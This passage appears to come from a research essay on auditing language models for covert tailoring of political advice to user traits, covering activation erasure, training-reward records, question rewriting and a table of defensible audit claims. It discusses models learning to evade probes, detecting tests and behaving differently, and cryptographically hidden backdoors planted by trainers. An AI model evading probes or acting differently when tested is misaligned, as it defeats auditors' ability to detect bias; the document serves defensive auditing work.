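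The best result so far comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen CVs that differed only in signs of race and gender. Simple prompts produced little bias, but when the prompts included realistic details about the company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Karvonen and Marks then moved each activation in the open models to the midpoint between the groups, along directions they had found in a separate synthetic dataset. This cut the differences to below 2.5% in every case, and usually to below 1%.

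The attribute was harder to isolate in other models. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) reversed the effect of neurons linked to race in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained, which suggests that the models spread the information more widely.

### The objection to erasure

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that erasure can fail in both directions. Suppose older users ask more often about pensions. A probe for age will tend to use the pension features too, and Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the age features alone would give perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the model's information about pensions and may leave some of the age information in place. The answers change,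 and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model was using age. In their experiments, erasure could even make a classifier use an attribute that it had not used before.

*LEACE* does not train a probe, but it also cannot separate age from pensions if the two are correlated in its data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for linear readers. When an attribute is associated with the task, equalising the averages over everyone must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute readable among cases with the same task label. He, Li and colleagues found attributes still readable in this way in representations of faces and chest X-rays. They also point out that a linear probe must fail on the data used to fit the eraser, so its failure there is no evidence that the erasure worked.

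The auditor can reduce the problem by fitting the eraser on matched users, so that old and young users ask about pensions equally often. The attribute must still be one that it makes sense to remove. *LIBERTy* (2026) restricts erasure to attributes that can be absent, such as a symptom, because changing someone's gender or occupation replaces one value with another. Similarly, Neplenbroek and colleagues could replace a user's identity in the activations but mostly could not remove it.

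Erasing a user attribute is also informative only when the model answers matched users differently. If a model recognises the test and treats all matched users alike, erasing their ages won't change its answers. The auditor would then do better to erase the model's recognition of tests and see whether its answers to those users start to differ.

### What the training rewarded

Training records can show whether a model had any reason to learn tailoring. In the simplest case, the reward r depends on the answer y and on an attribute a of the user. For a given question, the most that tailoring could gain is

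G = E_a[max_y r(y, a)] − max_y E_a[r(y, a)]

The first term is the average reward when each group gets its favourite answer, and the second is the average reward when everyone gets the best single answer. Suppose older users rate an argument about family homes at 0.9 and one about public services at 0.5, while younger users rate them at 0.4 and 0.8. With equal numbers of both, the average reward is 0.85 with tailoring and 0.65 with either argument alone, so G is 0.2. If everyone preferred the same argument, G would be zero.

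An auditor would look for training rewards that came from users, such as ratings, purchases or time spent in the app. She would check whether the model could see anything about the user during training, and whether different users rewarded different answers. Paid annotators put less pressure on a model to tailor its answers, but they may still prefer an answer that seems to suit the user they imagine.

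The auditor also needs to know how developers used each probe. If they used it as a penalty, as a filter or to choose between versions, the model may have been shaped to evade it, which could explain why the probe later detects no tailoring. A probe kept out of all these decisions may still miss tailoring, but not because training taught the model to evade it. The auditor can also run the matched-user test on saved versions of the model from before and after each stage of training. A version from before the first use of a probe cannot have learned to evade that probe.

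Good records can be more informative than a weak test. If they justified lowering the initial probability of hidden tailoring from 10% to 2%, a pass on the method that catches only 10% of cases would then lower it to 1.9%. Without the records, a pass on even the method that catches 60% of cases would leave the probability at 4.5%.

However, an absence of reward does not rule out tailoring, since a model can learn links between wording and answers just by imitating text. The records can also be wrong. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that its graders had accidentally scored chains of thought. The auditor also usually depends on the developer to hand over complete records.

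Tailoring is harder to detect when the developer is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some behaviours that no efficient test will find. Because the proof concerns deliberate concealment with cryptographic tools, it does not imply that ordinary training on user ratings hides tailoring this well, or that audits cannot catch less sophisticated concealment. It is also still possible to limit what the model learns about its users.

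### Withholding the user's information

A model cannot tailor its advice to information that it never receives. Suppose a user writes, "My dad died in March and tbh I'm on my own with this, should they really tax inheritances more?" A separate program turns this into "What are the main arguments for and against raising inheritance tax?", and the adviser sees only that. If X′ is the rewritten text, the data-processing inequality from earlier becomes

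I(A; Y | Q) ≤ I(A; X′ | Q)

If everyone who asks about the tax produces the same X′, the right-hand side is zero, provided no stored profile or earlier conversation reaches the adviser by another path. This holds however the adviser encodes information and whether or not it detects tests.

Removing names and stated facts does not stop a model from inferring personal traits. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs, the models inferred race from the college and became biased. A rewriting program that keeps the user's vocabulary could leak age or politics in the same way, and it could introduce its own slant by writing "death tax" for some users. But its output is a single sentence, so an auditor can run it on matched users and compare the results far more easily than with a page of advice. Leaks are even easier to find if the program chooses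 the sentence from a fixed list.

Follow-up messages weaken the guarantee because an adviser that sees the user's objections can still tailor its arguments by trial and error. To prevent this, the developer would have to rewrite every message separately, or give each question one answer and allow no follow-ups. Publishing one answer per question would also let everyone read and criticise what everyone else was told, though the answer could still persuade them all of something false.

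Without tailoring, a model would be considerably less helpful. A frightened patient would get the same explanation as a nurse, and a pregnant woman would get no special warning about a drug. Even on inheritance tax, a user would have to work out how the arguments apply to her family.

As a compromise, the user could pass on a short list of facts. With three reading levels and two countries, each question has six possible versions, so the answer can reveal at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits about the person, and an auditor can read all six. A service could also withhold information about the user only for contested political and moral questions, and not for medical advice.

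Rewritten questions are useful for auditing even if the developer never adopts them for users. With users' consent, an auditor could sample real conversations, rewrite the questions, generate new answers and compare them with the answers users received. The adviser gave those original answers in real use, so it can no longer hide any tailoring in them. A grader would still have to sort the differences, because some would be helpful and some would reflect details lost in the rewriting. But if lonely users' answers differed most from the standard ones, that would be hard to dismiss.

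### Claims an auditor could defend

An auditor can combine these kinds of evidence, but each supports a different claim. In order of strength, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What she has to show | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no tailoring." | Which methods she used | The methods might miss nearly everything |
| "These probes found no representation of these attributes that affects the answers." | The class of probes, the layers and positions, and erasure tests with random controls | The model may use another encoding, another attribute or the wording itself |
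| "We found none, using methods that catch a stated share of planted tailoring." | A blind audit with decoys, and the false-alarm rate | Real tailoring may not resemble the planted cases |
| "In addition, training gave the model no reward for tailoring or for evading our probes." | Complete training records and tests of saved versions | Records may contain errors, and imitation needs no reward |
| "Tailoring is below a stated bound for stated users and questions." | An equivalence test for each group, on conversations that the model could not tell from real use | Other users, other questions and later versions may differ |

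The last claim might read, "On each of these 50 questions, this version recommended the policy to lonely users and to other users at rates less than two percentage points apart, in conversations sampled from real use in September." A reader can dispute the margin, the questions or the way the auditor identified lonely users. Another auditor can repeat the measurement, whereas "we found no tailoring" doesn't specify a measurement to repeat.
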